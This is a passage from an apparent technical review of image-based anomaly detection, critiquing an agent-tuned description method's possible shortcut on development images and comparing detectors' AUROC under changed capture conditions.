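The method could also pick up a shortcut from its few examples, since the agent revised the descriptions to raise the score on images from the same collection. In the extrusion case, the agent wrote in its final description of a good print that the background may be dark or light, apparently to stop Jev from relying on the background. AUROC on the development images rose from 74 to 78 per cent, but the agent had changed other phrases too. Changing only the background behind the same print would show whether the wording about the background worked.

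None of the five cases tested a changed camera or lamp. Megahed and Chen acknowledge that the images come from fairly stable conditions and suggest that a few new reference images might be enough to adapt the models. That seems plausible for the references, but the calibration might also need new labelled defects.

*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) did test changed imaging conditions, on faults such as missing or misplaced parts. The figures here are averages of its results for five products. CSAD, the best detector on unaltered images, fell from 97.7 to 68.2 per cent AUROC. AnomalyCLIP, a detector based on CLIP, fell only from 57.3 to 54.3 per cent, but it was already close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The paper's own detector, which trains on synthetic anomalies, fell from 93.2 to 92.5 per cent, even without the training augmentations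 that overlapped with the test conditions. That overlap suggests the changed conditions were at least partly software alterations, which are easier to prepare for than a new camera.
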